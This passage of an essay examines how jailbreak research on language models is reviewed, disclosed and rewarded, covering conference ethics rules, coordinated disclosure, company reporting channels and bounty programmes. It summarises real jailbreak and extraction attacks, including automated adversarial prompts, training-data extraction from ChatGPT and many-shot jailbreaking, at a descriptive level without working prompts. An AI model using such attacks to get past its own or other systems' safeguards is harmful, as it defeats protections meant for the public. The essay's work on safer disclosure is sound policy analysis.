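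Their title goes further than their evidence. They accept that newer models may well be harder to attack on average, but complain that nobody can properly measure progress against the worst attacks. That supports saying that progress is unknown, but not that there isn't any. Two of the four, Rando and Nicholas Carlini, now work at Anthropic, which might welcome fewer papers about breaking its models. But the four also criticise developers for hiding how their defences work, so the paper doesn't read as a defence of developers' interests.

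### Should reviewers care how dangerous an attack is?

Researchers who attack anonymised data have had a similar argument. Francis and Wagner (2024) found in *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* that several prominent attack papers had exaggerated the danger, usually because they did not compare the attack with a simple guess.

Their main example is an attack that the US Census Bureau carried out on its own published statistics. Given ideal information about people's addresses, ages and sex, the attack predicted race and ethnicity for 64% of people, and 75% of those predictions were right. But assuming that everyone on a block belongs to its majority group gives predictions for 98% of people, and 75% of those are also right. By then the Bureau had redesigned how it protects the census, which made the data less useful and led to two lawsuits.

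Jailbreak papers need the same kind of comparison, with what an attacker could find through a search engine or get by asking the model directly. Many attacks would then look less impressive. Francis and Wagner think that reviewers might reject papers they would accept today, and that fewer researchers would look for weaknesses before criminals do. They therefore recommend that reviewers accept a paper if its attack is novel and interesting, even when the present risk is low, because it may inspire a more dangerous attack later.

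This overlaps with Rando's position. Both sides would reject a known attack with a slightly better score, and both would welcome a new kind of weakness. They disagree about weaknesses in systems that nobody claims are secure. Rando doubts that such findings transfer to anything else, while Francis and Wagner would publish them if the idea was new. Their rule also has the advantage of not penalizing authors who admit that an attack is harmless.

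Their advice needs some care when applied to jailbreaks, however. Francis and Wagner asked dozens of colleagues and searched online, and found no case of anyone maliciously identifying people in anonymised data, so publishing an attack in that field seems to do little harm. Criminals do use jailbreaks, as the Russian-speaking hacker's tool shows. How dangerous an attack is should therefore influence when and how researchers publish the details, even if it may be a poor reason to reject a paper.

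### Which models do the papers attack?

Nobody seems to have published a count of jailbreak papers by year and target model. Rando says such papers keep appearing but gives no figures, so it is not established that academics mostly attack the newest closed model. The studies in the previous section attacked both open-weight and closed models.

Such a count would be feasible. Francis and Wagner cite a 2021 survey that lists 65 papers on just one kind of privacy attack. For *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026) searched the papers of the four leading security conferences from 2000 to 2024 for words about ethics. They tried the same for research on attacks in general and found the subject too broad, but "jailbreak" is much more specific. A useful count would also record whether each paper found a new weakness, since that is what Rando and the critics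 disagree about.

Authors have good reasons to choose a well-known closed model. An attack on a model that readers use themselves will probably attract more readers than an attack on an obscure one. Within days of GPT-5's release, the press had reported three claims to have broken it. The work is also more relevant, because a weakness in a popular product can affect its users now. USENIX tells machine-learning authors to explain how general and how practical their attack is, and the easiest way to show that an attack is practical is to carry it out on a real product.

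Cost matters too. A researcher can attack a model through its developer's service with an account, no special hardware, and often only a few dollars. Some other AI security research is much more expensive. Rando and colleagues note that a proper study of poisoned training data would require training large models from scratch, which can cost millions of dollars per model.

Rando's own tests will also often lead authors to attack the latest model from a large company, because they require a target that its makers call robust, and those companies make the most prominent promises. A published defence for an open-weight model, which Rando gives as an example, would also qualify, but a newspaper is unlikely to report that it has been broken.

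### What if the target has changed?

Suppose one group reports in January that its attack works on 60% of requests to a closed model, and another group reports 40% in June for a different attack on a model with the same name. The first attack may be better, but in the spring the developer may also have quietly blocked part of what both attacks rely on. If a third group then tries the January attack and gets 5%, it cannot tell whether the developer fixed the weakness or the original result was wrong.

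Rando and colleagues describe this as a general problem with closed models, which developers update silently. An outsider also attacks a whole system, which may include filters before and after the model, and usually cannot tell which part refused. When a developer retires the model, nobody outside the company can repeat the experiment. Good papers have this problem as much as bad ones, because an author can publish every prompt, every answer and all the code but cannot supply the model that was tested.

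Other researchers can download the same open-weight model years later, run the attack again and examine what happens inside the model. But the download doesn't include the classifiers and monitoring that protect the leading closed models, so readers may learn little from the result about the products most people use. A careful author can test both kinds of model, so that others can check the open-weight result and see from the closed model whether the weakness matters in practice. Publishing the closed model's exact version, the test dates and the saved answers at least lets readers see what the author saw.

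Conferences ask for reproducible work but can do little to enforce it. USENIX requires every paper for its 2027 meeting to explain how reviewers can get the code and data, or why they can't. It accepts the risk of misuse as a reason to keep some material private. ICLR makes its reproducibility statement optional.

### What conferences ask of authors

The main conferences differ most on whether authors must warn the developer. NeurIPS has a rule on this, while ICML's *Research Ethics* has none of its own and refers authors to the NeurIPS code for a fuller discussion. USENIX Security had the strictest rule in 2026 and has since relaxed its requirements.

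| Conference | Warning the developer | Discussing ethics | Power to reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | Authors should follow the disclosure procedures of the system's owner | Authors must complete a checklist and should state foreseeable harms | Ethics reviewers only advise; programme chairs can reject in extreme cases |
| ICML 2026 | No specific rule | Authors must discuss direct risks; ICML encourages them to propose remedies | Reviewers flag concerns in set categories |
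| USENIX Security 2026 | Authors should report a flaw as soon as they find it, and before submission unless they can justify a delay | Compulsory appendix | Chairs could reject a paper without review if the appendix was missing or inadequate |
| USENIX Security 2027 | The call does not repeat the 2026 rule, but recommends the 2026 guidelines | Appendix "strongly encouraged" | The committee can still reject a paper on ethical grounds |

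Authors can follow the NeurIPS rule only if the developer has a working procedure for reporting jailbreaks, and Google has said that disclosure programmes are not the right answer to jailbreaks. The rule also lets the company that receives the report set the terms of disclosure.

In 2026, USENIX took a different approach and set expectations for authors that didn't depend on the company's policy. Authors had to say whom they had told about their findings and what had happened. If they tested a live service, they had to consider the costs to its owner and the effects on its other users, and explain why the experiment was necessary. They could break a service's terms of use if they had weighed the risks and concluded that doing so was appropriate. This matters for jailbreak research because a conference that required compliance with those terms would let developers decide who may test their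 models.

### Do reviewers enforce the rules?

Hantke and colleagues report that USENIX Security rejected over 20% of papers in the first cycle for its 2025 meeting, mainly because they lacked a newly compulsory ethics section. Many authors had not expected the rule. A conference can therefore make authors write about ethics, but checking whether they really warned a developer in time takes more work than spotting a missing section.

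The same study examined 99 calls for papers and included interviews with 20 researchers, some of whom had chaired conference committees. Interviewees complained that the rules were complicated, differed between conferences and changed from year to year. Several warned that too many rules would lead to superficial compliance, with authors asking a language model to write the ethics section. USENIX then made the section optional after two meetings, which may reduce superficial compliance but also supports the complaint that the rules keep changing.

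At NeurIPS, an ethics specialist normally sees a paper only if someone on the programme committee flags it. The review form lists "safety and security" among the possible concerns, so a reviewer can easily flag a jailbreak paper. NeurIPS says the process is not meant to punish anyone. Rejection is rare and follows only a gross violation, and in past cases the conference invited authors to revise and resubmit. Reviewers can also express milder doubts by lowering the score, because the two highest scores are only for papers with no unaddressed ethical considerations.

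There seems to be no public figure for how often committees have rejected attack papers because the authors failed to warn the developer. Both NeurIPS and USENIX let authors post a preprint before or during review, and NeurIPS held its main ethics review in July 2026, by which time an attack could have been online for months. Reviewers can then reject the paper, but they cannot make the attack private again. The 2026 USENIX rule handled timing better because authors were supposed to warn the developer as soon as they found the flaw, but even that rule could not stop anyone who was content with a preprint and the attention it brought.

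## What happens between finding a jailbreak and publishing it?

Before submitting a paper to a conference, the person who found the jailbreak has to decide whom to tell, how long to wait before publishing, whether to warn other companies whose models may have the same weakness, and what to leave out of the published version. These decisions matter most to the public, and the finder usually makes them alone.

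Software security has had a procedure for this for decades, called coordinated disclosure. Researchers who attack AI models have borrowed it, with mixed success.

### How it works for ordinary software

Suppose someone finds a flaw in a web browser. The finder reports it privately to the browser's maker and agrees not to publish it for a limited period, called an embargo. The maker releases an update that fixes the flaw, and the finder then publishes an account of it and takes the credit. If the flaw also affects other companies' products, the finder can ask a coordinator for help. CERT/CC has done this work since 1988, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. It takes reports, arranges fixes with the affected companies and then publishes an advisory.

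The embargo needs an end date to be fair to both sides. The finder agrees to delay publicity, and the end date keeps the maker from suppressing the report indefinitely. A deadline, commonly 90 days, also gives the maker a good reason to repair the flaw sooner.

Anthropic looks for flaws in other people's software and has detailed rules for reporting them. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) describes the rules in force until the end of 2026, which give the software's maintainers 90 days. If they don't answer within 30 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator. Once a patch is available, Anthropic waits another 45 days before sharing full technical details, presumably so that users have time to install it. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the deadline is seven days.

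This procedure suits jailbreaks poorly because a developer can't show that it has blocked every reworded version, so the finder can't clearly tell when it is safe to publish. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) complained that people still reported AI harms ad hoc, and proposed adapting the software procedure to machine learning.

### Three papers whose authors warned the companies

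Researchers were already warning companies before that proposal, but in very different ways. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues presented a way to produce jailbreaks automatically. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got ChatGPT to recite text from its training data, which its safety training had seemed to prevent. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) described a jailbreak that exploits how much text newer models can read at once.

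| | Zou and colleagues, July 2023 | Nasr and colleagues, November 2023 | Anthropic, April 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom they told | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | OpenAI, and the makers of the public models in the study | Other AI developers and some academics |
| Time from warning to publication | A few days | 90 days | Not stated |
| What changed | The companies took "preliminary measures" | OpenAI blocked the attack in ChatGPT | Anthropic added defences; what other developers did is not public |

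Zou and colleagues published on a Thursday, and Metz (2023) reported in the *New York Times* that they had told Anthropic, Google and OpenAI earlier that week. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #17* also lists Meta and mentions the preliminary measures. The companies' public replies were vague. OpenAI thanked the researchers, Anthropic said there was more work to do, and Google said it would keep improving Bard, its chatbot at the time.

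Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini co-wrote both 2023 papers, one published after a few days' warning in July and the other after a 90-day warning that began in August. Neither paper explains the difference, but a sensible reason is that an embargo is most useful when the company can repair the flaw before it ends. Zou and colleagues doubted that anyone could adequately fix the weakness they had found, and expected only the printed examples to stop working. The ChatGPT leak affected one production model, as far as Nasr and colleagues could tell, and the specific attack was easy to block. Even so, waiting a few more weeks would have done Zou and colleagues little harm, and the companies could have used the time to test filters.

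The 90-day figure also makes the second case look better than it was. In a blog post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, the researchers say that they noticed the strange behaviour on 11 July, understood it on 31 July and told OpenAI on 30 August, a month later. Under the 2026 USENIX rule, they would have been asked to report such a serious privacy leak at once. Other people had meanwhile found the same trick independently, and at least one of them posted about it in early August without realising that the output was training data. The attack was therefore already partly public when the embargo began.

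The attack later stopped working in ChatGPT, but The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data* reported a test in which the same OpenAI model still seemed vulnerable when served through Microsoft's cloud. If so, telling the developer had not been enough to protect customers who reached the model through another company. 404 Media's *Google Researchers’ Attack Prompts ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data* drew attention to the personal information in the output, and 404 Media later found that ChatGPT was flagging the researchers' request as a violation of its terms. Nasr and colleagues had warned that such a patch stops one attack without fixing the underlying problem, that the model memorises a good deal of its training data and can be induced to reveal it.

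Anthropic's case is unusual because a developer found the jailbreak and warned its competitors. It held a meeting with many of them and presented its countermeasures along with the attack, which is more than an outside researcher can usually offer. After extra safety training, the jailbreak still worked but needed a longer prompt. Changing the prompt before the model reads it worked better, cutting the attack success rate from 61% to 2% in one test. Anthropic had not yet measured how much that defence reduced the model's usefulness.

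Both jailbreak papers gave similar reasons for publishing: the attack was simple, others would probably find it anyway, and models were not yet dangerous enough for it to do great harm. The last reason was fairly persuasive in 2023 and 2024, but it is much weaker for someone who breaks a leading model in 2026. Zhu and colleagues found that strong models now keep most of their abilities when jailbroken.

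### Whom can a finder tell?

Zou and colleagues, who came from Carnegie Mellon, Google DeepMind and the Center for AI Safety, had no trouble reaching the companies. Someone without such connections depends on official channels. Barton-Cooper and Gleave surveyed those channels in August 2026. The table follows their account, except for OpenAI's public form, which comes from a separate survey of reporting systems.

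| Company | Where a jailbreak report can go | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A bounty programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; an open channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | The bounty requires acceptance and a confidentiality agreement; the open channel is unpaid and narrow |
| OpenAI | A bounty programme for the same weapons; a public form for reporting content | The bounty has similar conditions; the form offers no route to publication |
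| Google DeepMind | A feedback button and a legal complaint form in its products | Its disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks |
| SpaceXAI | An email address for safety matters | Its bounty programme excludes problems with the model |
| Meta | No dedicated channel | It excludes jailbreaks and other problems with model content |

Barton-Cooper sent a report to SpaceXAI at this address in October 2025 and received only an automated reply. Its screenshots included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a highly destructive chemical weapon. This is one report, and the company may have acted on it without saying so. But a finder who hears nothing can't tell whether the weakness has been fixed, and so doesn't know when it would be safe to publish.

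A company can use a jailbreak report to write a temporary filter, search its records for earlier misuse or test its next model, even if a proper repair takes years. Google's argument that jailbreaks take long-term work to fix is therefore a poor reason to refuse reports, though it may be true of the underlying weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's alternatives and found them unsuitable. The feedback button lets a user label an answer as unsafe but not explain the method that produced it, and the legal form includes a warning that Google may take no action.

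They also suggest that companies may ignore reports because they fear lawsuits. If a jailbreak later contributes to a disaster, a written warning in the company's inbox could help the victims prove negligence. The incentive is real, but there is no direct evidence that it explains SpaceXAI's silence or Google's policy, and outsiders can't tell whether a company is deliberately ignoring reports or just neglecting its inbox.

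Anthropic has different rules for reporting cyber and biological jailbreaks. Anyone can report a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing a confidentiality agreement, and may tell other affected companies. Somebody who finds a jailbreak for biological weapons has to be admitted to the bounty programme before reporting it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since Anthropic opened the cyber channel after the US government's intervention over Fable 5. That is probably part of the explanation, but cybersecurity also has a long tradition of open disclosure, and biosecurity experts have more reason to worry about details leaking.

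Many finders never reach these obstacles. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. It found that many AI researchers did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels, and that even fewer knew about coordinators such as CERT/CC. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports, and only two asked whether the finder had already published the flaw or was about to, though recipients said they needed to know this to decide which reports were urgent.

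### How long should the finder wait?

The 90 days that Nasr and colleagues allowed before publishing follows a practice in software security. Software companies may soon have less time. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would shorten the deadlines it gives others.

| What Anthropic's deadline covers | Until the end of 2026 | Reports from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious flaws | 90 days | 30 days |
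| Other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
| Calling in a coordinator if nobody replies | 30 days | 15 days |
| Full technical details after a patch | 45 days | 30 days |
| Flaws that attackers already exploit | 7 days | 7 days |

Anthropic's main argument is that undisclosed bugs no longer stay secret. The 90-day embargo was based on the assumption that nobody else would find the same bug in the meantime, but if one AI model can find it, another probably can too. Anthropic reports that rediscovery is becoming more common. It adds that models can now help write fixes, so maintainers should need less time.

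One objection to Anthropic's new 30-day limit for serious flaws is that finding flaws has become faster than fixing them. At a July 2026 forum held by the CVE Program (2026), which maintains a public catalogue of software flaws, participants described a growing workload at every stage from checking reports to repairing products. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, notes that some serious flaws Anthropic reported have already gone unpublished for more than 90 days. Anthropic is giving the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days. It will also negotiate longer periods for software that is hard to update, and it tries to send a patch with each report.

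The argument about rediscovery applies at least as well to jailbreaks, and it favours a short embargo. Other people stumbled on the ChatGPT attack within a month, and in 2024 Anthropic published its own jailbreak partly because it expected someone else to find it soon. FAR.AI has since found dozens of universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 by combining known techniques at random, and criminals can do the same. A short embargo also makes sense because the developer of a closed model can repair it for everyone at once, whereas a browser's maker has to wait for users to install the update.

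A short deadline may run out before the developer has anything better than a filter for the exact prompt. A finder could then report on the due date that the jailbreak exists and how severe it is, but withhold the prompts. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a similar arrangement, in which developers would let finders give a general description of their work after a fix or a reasonable period, whichever the terms specify.

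No major developer seems to accept a fixed disclosure deadline for jailbreaks in its own models. People who report jailbreaks through Anthropic's cyber channel may publish after coordinating the timing with the company. Participants in its bounty programme need its consent to publish, even after a fix. Anthropic has defensible reasons to be more careful with a jailbreak for biological weapons than with a software bug. But a software maintainer given a 30-day deadline by Anthropic could fairly ask why the company does not set itself even a longer one.

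### Should the finder warn other companies?

A jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on others, so publishing it once the first company has patched can leave the others exposed. A careful finder would test the main rival models and warn each company whose model fails. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that filling in forms for a dozen organisations could take a day or more. Most finders probably tell one company and hope that it passes the warning on, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers do so.

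The companies have a private arrangement that could help. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about jailbreaks, threats and dangerous capabilities. The agreement covers only major risks to public safety and national security, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Forum had previously helped notify researchers at other firms about jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing, so the agreement gave an existing practice a firmer legal basis.

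The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members have since shared whole repositories of jailbreaks, and that this has helped them improve their safeguards. Most outsiders could not have learned this from the companies' own reporting pages. Sharing is voluntary, and the Forum gives no figures for how many jailbreaks its members have exchanged or how quickly anyone fixed them. The agreement still covered only members, though the Forum planned a trial with other leading developers. Someone who reports a jailbreak to one member has no way to learn whether the others know about it.

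More openness might discourage companies from sharing information. In its slides for a May 2026 workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum warned against designing such schemes so that sharing information accidentally triggers a duty to report to regulators. Companies would prefer to avoid that duty anyway, but they probably would share less if every exchange could start an official inquiry. Publishing yearly totals, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest, would avoid that problem and let outsiders see whether members use the agreement much.

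FLARE-AI, which its makers released in July 2026, approaches the problem from the finder's side. It grew out of work that includes a 2025 proposal by 34 authors, which Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarised as a call for better reporting systems and protection for outside researchers. A finder uses it as follows:

1. The finder answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether a malicious person could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material.
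2. The form then shows only the relevant questions. Six answers are compulsory, and a thorough report can have up to 30.
3. From the models that the finder names, the software suggests which developers, coordinators and public databases should hear about the flaw.
4. The finder chooses among them or downloads the report to send privately. FLARE-AI does not keep a copy by default.

One possible recipient of jailbreak reports is CERT/CC. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC's experts will review reports from FLARE-AI and, where justified, coordinate disclosure with the affected developers and with companies that build on their models. This could have helped with the ChatGPT leak, if the version in Microsoft's cloud was indeed still vulnerable. CERT/CC's note on the jailbreak that affected eight vendors suggests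 that an organisation set up to handle software vulnerabilities can handle at least some jailbreaks.

FLARE-AI has several weaknesses, and its makers acknowledge most of them. At launch it could deliver reports to only a few organisations. Nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. It makes worthless reports as easy to send to a dozen companies as good ones, and software maintainers already receive more reports than they can check. Each additional recipient also increases the risk that an unpatched jailbreak will leak. The most serious limit is that a company can still ignore a well-written report.

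Barton-Cooper and Gleave go further and propose a clearinghouse, an independent organisation between finders and developers. It would check who submitted a jailbreak, rate its severity on a common scale, and notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time. An embargo would give them reasonable time to respond. Afterwards, the clearinghouse would help the finder publish, pay a bounty funded by the developers, and release statistics on how long each company took to fix its models.

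This would fill the main gap in FLARE-AI, because a company that ignored a warning would look bad in the published figures. It would also settle disputes over severity, which developers now decide for themselves. But there are good objections:

- A clearinghouse would hold working attacks on many models at once, which would make it an attractive target for criminals and foreign governments. FLARE-AI avoids much of this risk by not storing reports.
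- Developers would fund the bounties, so the organisation could come under pressure to rate their failures gently.
- Companies that exclude jailbreaks from their programmes today could simply decline to join. The clearinghouse could still email them, as Barton-Cooper did.
- One embargo for several companies has to end on one date. If three have a fix by then and a fourth does not, publication punishes the fourth company's users, and waiting rewards the slowest developer.
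- Identity checks would keep out some criminals, but also hobbyists who prefer to stay anonymous.

CERT/CC has dealt with slow companies and shared embargoes throughout its history, so these problems do not rule out a clearinghouse for jailbreaks. The risk of theft is harder to dismiss, because a stolen collection of universal jailbreaks might remain useful for a long time if developers had blocked only the exact prompts. It would be sensible to start with cyber jailbreaks, where the clearinghouse could borrow staff and procedures from software security, and to keep the most dangerous biological material with the developers and a few government testers.

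### What should the finder leave out?

Zou and colleagues tried to compromise. They published their method and code because they thought any determined team could discover the attack, but Metz reports that they withheld some of the strings they had used, to prevent widespread misuse. This can't have achieved much, since readers had the method, which co-author Zico Kolter told Metz could quickly produce any number of new attacks. Withholding examples helps when they are hard to produce, as with a jailbreak that took an expert weeks of manual work.

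Also withholding the code used to be a much stronger precaution, because attackers needed skill and patience to rebuild the method from a description. The AI agents that Fang and colleagues built can now do this quickly, and the rebuilt attacks keep much of their effectiveness even when the agents have only the paper. Someone who wants to keep a dangerous attack from spreading therefore has to leave out part of the explanation too, at least until developers have had time to respond.

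Leaving the full prompts and answers out of a paper makes the jailbreak claim harder for other researchers to check. The finder can partly solve this by giving the prompts and answers to the developer and to an independent tester, such as the UK AI Security Institute, and naming the tester in the paper.

Some evidence should be left out of even a private report. If a jailbreak produces sexual images of children, possessing or sending them may be a crime. Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting systems warn people about this. When a report involves such images, FLARE-AI stops the normal process and directs the finder to the appropriate authorities.

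## What do bug bounties for jailbreaks pay for?

Someone who finds a jailbreak and keeps it private gives up some of the publicity of being first, and the developer can make up for that with money. Software companies do this through bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws under set rules. AI companies at first refused to pay for jailbreaks. Anthropic and OpenAI now do, but mostly for universal jailbreaks related to biological or chemical weapons, which finders must promise to keep secret.

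### From excluding jailbreaks to buying them

OpenAI opened its first bug bounty in April 2023, with rewards of up to $20,000. The program rewarded 14 flaws on the first day, at an average of $1,287.50, according to SC Media. It did not pay for jailbreaks. TechTarget quoted the rule that the content of prompts and answers was "strictly out of scope" unless it had a further effect on security that OpenAI could verify. OpenAI's reason was that safety problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI launches bug bounty to keep its tech secure*.

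Google makes much the same argument against disclosure programmes, and the argument has the same flaw, because a report can be useful long before the vulnerability is properly fixed.

Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (August 2024) reported that no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers. This was slightly too strong, because Anthropic already ran a small private programme with the bounty company HackerOne that paid people who found safety problems in its released models. That month, Anthropic added an offer of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of safeguards it had not yet released.

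OpenAI began buying universal jailbreaks in July 2025, but it still excludes jailbreaks from its public programmes. In March 2026 it opened a public bounty for safety problems (OpenAI, 2026). The bounty covers, for example, text that an attacker plants to hijack a user's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time. Its rules exclude jailbreaks, specifically including those that only make a model rude or produce information easily found with a search engine. The Molotov cocktail conversations with GPT-5 would have earned nothing under this rule. OpenAI may make exceptions for flaws that lead directly to harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps", which is a milder version of its 2023 objection.

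So the bounties do little to encourage the quick claims that follow a release. Security firms make those for publicity, and no major developer would pay for them.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have offered

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two tests of classifiers that the company was developing to block help with weapons. In the test announced in August 2024, participants had to find a universal jailbreak, one that would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions in detail. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, about 16 hours each, and nobody found one. But a filter is easier to make robust when it can also refuse many harmless requests. The prototype tested here refused too many of them and cost a lot to run, so Anthropic thought it might not be practical to use.

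In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to get a similar system to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. It offered no prize until the third day, when it promised $10,000 to the first person to get all eight answers and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours and had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model. Four participants got all eight answers, none of them before the sixth day.

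Anthropic decided that only one of the four finishers, a team of two, had used a universal jailbreak. It called another borderline, partly because the participant had to feed the model parts of the last answer. It paid both promised prizes and gave the two finishers who had won neither a further $25,000 between them, for a total of $55,000.

That May, Anthropic (2025) offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an updated system on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When this programme ended, its participants moved to another one on the new Claude Opus 4. Anthropic also began to let people report a universal jailbreak for biological weapons even if they had found it on social media or a forum rather than invented it.

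OpenAI's prizes began with its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), which covered the version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks for its user. The company offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to get answers to ten questions about biological and chemical risks, and $10,000 to the first team to get them with several jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) had the same prizes, but also required that the winning prompt not trigger moderation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) had only five questions, which made the task easier unless the questions were harder. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) doubled the prize and made the programme permanent.

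| Programme | What participants attacked | Top prize | When | Who could enter | Result announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | Prototype classifiers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $15,000 | Two months | Invited researchers | No universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic, February 2025 | Classifiers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $20,000 | 3 to 10 February | Anyone | Four finished, one with a universal jailbreak |
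| Anthropic, May 2025 | Updated classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $25,000 | Until 18 May | Invited researchers; others could apply | None when the programme closed |
| OpenAI, July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | $25,000 | From 29 July | Invited or accepted applicants | None in OpenAI's later announcements |
| OpenAI, September 2025 | GPT-5 | $25,000 | From 16 September | The same | The same |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | $25,000, later $50,000 | Until 27 July | The same | The same |
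| OpenAI, July 2026 | GPT-5.6, later models to follow | $50,000 | Ongoing | The same | The same |

Anthropic's programmes of 2024 and May 2025 tested safeguards before release, so the company could still change what it released if an attack succeeded. Testing in OpenAI's GPT-5 bounty began 40 days after the model's public release. OpenAI had used other outside testers before the launch, so the bounty was an additional check, but during those 40 days criminals could have used any jailbreak it later uncovered.

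### Fifteen dollars an hour

The February 2025 challenge paid $55,000 for about 3,700 hours of work, or roughly $15 an hour, and only four teams received any of it. In HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, one of the two people who shared the top prize praises the "high return on investment" of such collaboration. The return was high for Anthropic, which would have paid $370,000 for the same hours from consultants charging $100 an hour.

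A bounty is cheap because the company pays only for success, while failed attempts also help to test the system. This isn't necessarily unfair to the participants. Some of them took part in the first two days, when there was no prize, so money can't have been their only motive. But somebody who does this for a living has to compare the prize with other work. The attempt is worthwhile only if

chance of winning × prize > hours needed × value of an hour

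Suppose a specialist could earn $100 an hour elsewhere and expects the attempt to take 100 hours. To break even, the specialist needs a 40% chance of winning a $25,000 prize, or a 20% chance of winning a $50,000 one. If only the first winner is paid, that chance falls with every capable rival who enters.

Paying only the first winner also limits what the company learns. Someone who finds a different universal jailbreak a day later is eligible only for a discretionary award under the rules, and may decide not to report it. Anthropic avoided this in February 2025 by paying all four finishers, though it hadn't promised to. In its July 2026 announcement, OpenAI no longer reserves the $50,000 for the first universal jailbreak, so later finders may also have a claim.

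OpenAI pays considerably more for the best software flaws than for jailbreaks. It raised the maximum reward for software flaws from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025. In November 2026, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, it added bonuses that can bring the total to $172,000, more than three times the prize for a universal biological jailbreak. Jailbreaks almost certainly don't qualify, because the new rewards are for vulnerabilities in OpenAI's software and the company has excluded jailbreaks from its public bounties since 2023. A prompt that exposed other customers' data might qualify, but OpenAI would be paying for the data leak rather than the jailbreak.

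Hardly anyone earns the maximum for a software flaw, so the comparison makes jailbreaks look more neglected than they are. An ordinary critical flaw in ChatGPT has a base reward of up to $30,000, which is less than the $50,000 prize for a universal jailbreak. The larger difference is in how many findings earn a reward. By March 2026 OpenAI had paid for 409 software vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. Someone who looks for software flaws can therefore expect a series of smaller payments, while someone who looks for a universal jailbreak may win the prize but will more probably get nothing, or a smaller award at OpenAI's discretion.

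### Do higher rewards bring better reports?

Nobody seems to have measured how jailbreakers respond to larger prizes. The closest evidence comes from ordinary software. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) studied what happened after Google raised the maximum reward for flaws in its most important systems from $31,337 to $101,010 in July 2024 and left the lowest tier unchanged. They counted 957 distinct flaws from 487 people between January 2023 and December 2024. They compared these with 367 flaws from two other Google programmes whose rewards had stayed the same.

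The number of flaws rose by about 13 a month, or 37%, but Wang and colleagues could not distinguish this jump from chance once they allowed for the trends before and after the change. The evidence is better for the most valuable reports, those of flaws in the most important systems. These rose by three a month, and the jump remained statistically significant after allowing for trends. The comparison programmes showed no significant change for any kind of flaw.

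To see how much extra work the money had bought, Wang and colleagues calculated an elasticity:

elasticity = percentage change in flaws per month / percentage change in average reward paid

Reports that Google's reviewers marked as exceptionally good rose from 1.5 to 4.67 a month, or 211%, while the average reward for them rose 157%. The number of reports therefore rose 1.34% for each 1% rise in the reward, an elasticity of 1.34. For flaws of high or critical severity, the average reward rose 230% but the number of reports rose only 55%, an elasticity of 0.24. For flaws in the most important systems, the elasticity was 7.24, but there were so few cases that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 32. Higher rewards probably brought Google better reports, but these figures are not a sound basis for predicting how many more another company would get.

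People who had already taken part in Google's program turned to more valuable targets, and a small group of very productive researchers joined, but Google did not attract more newcomers than before. Wang and colleagues suggest that most participants report flaws they happen to find and care little about what they earn, while professionals go where the pay is best.

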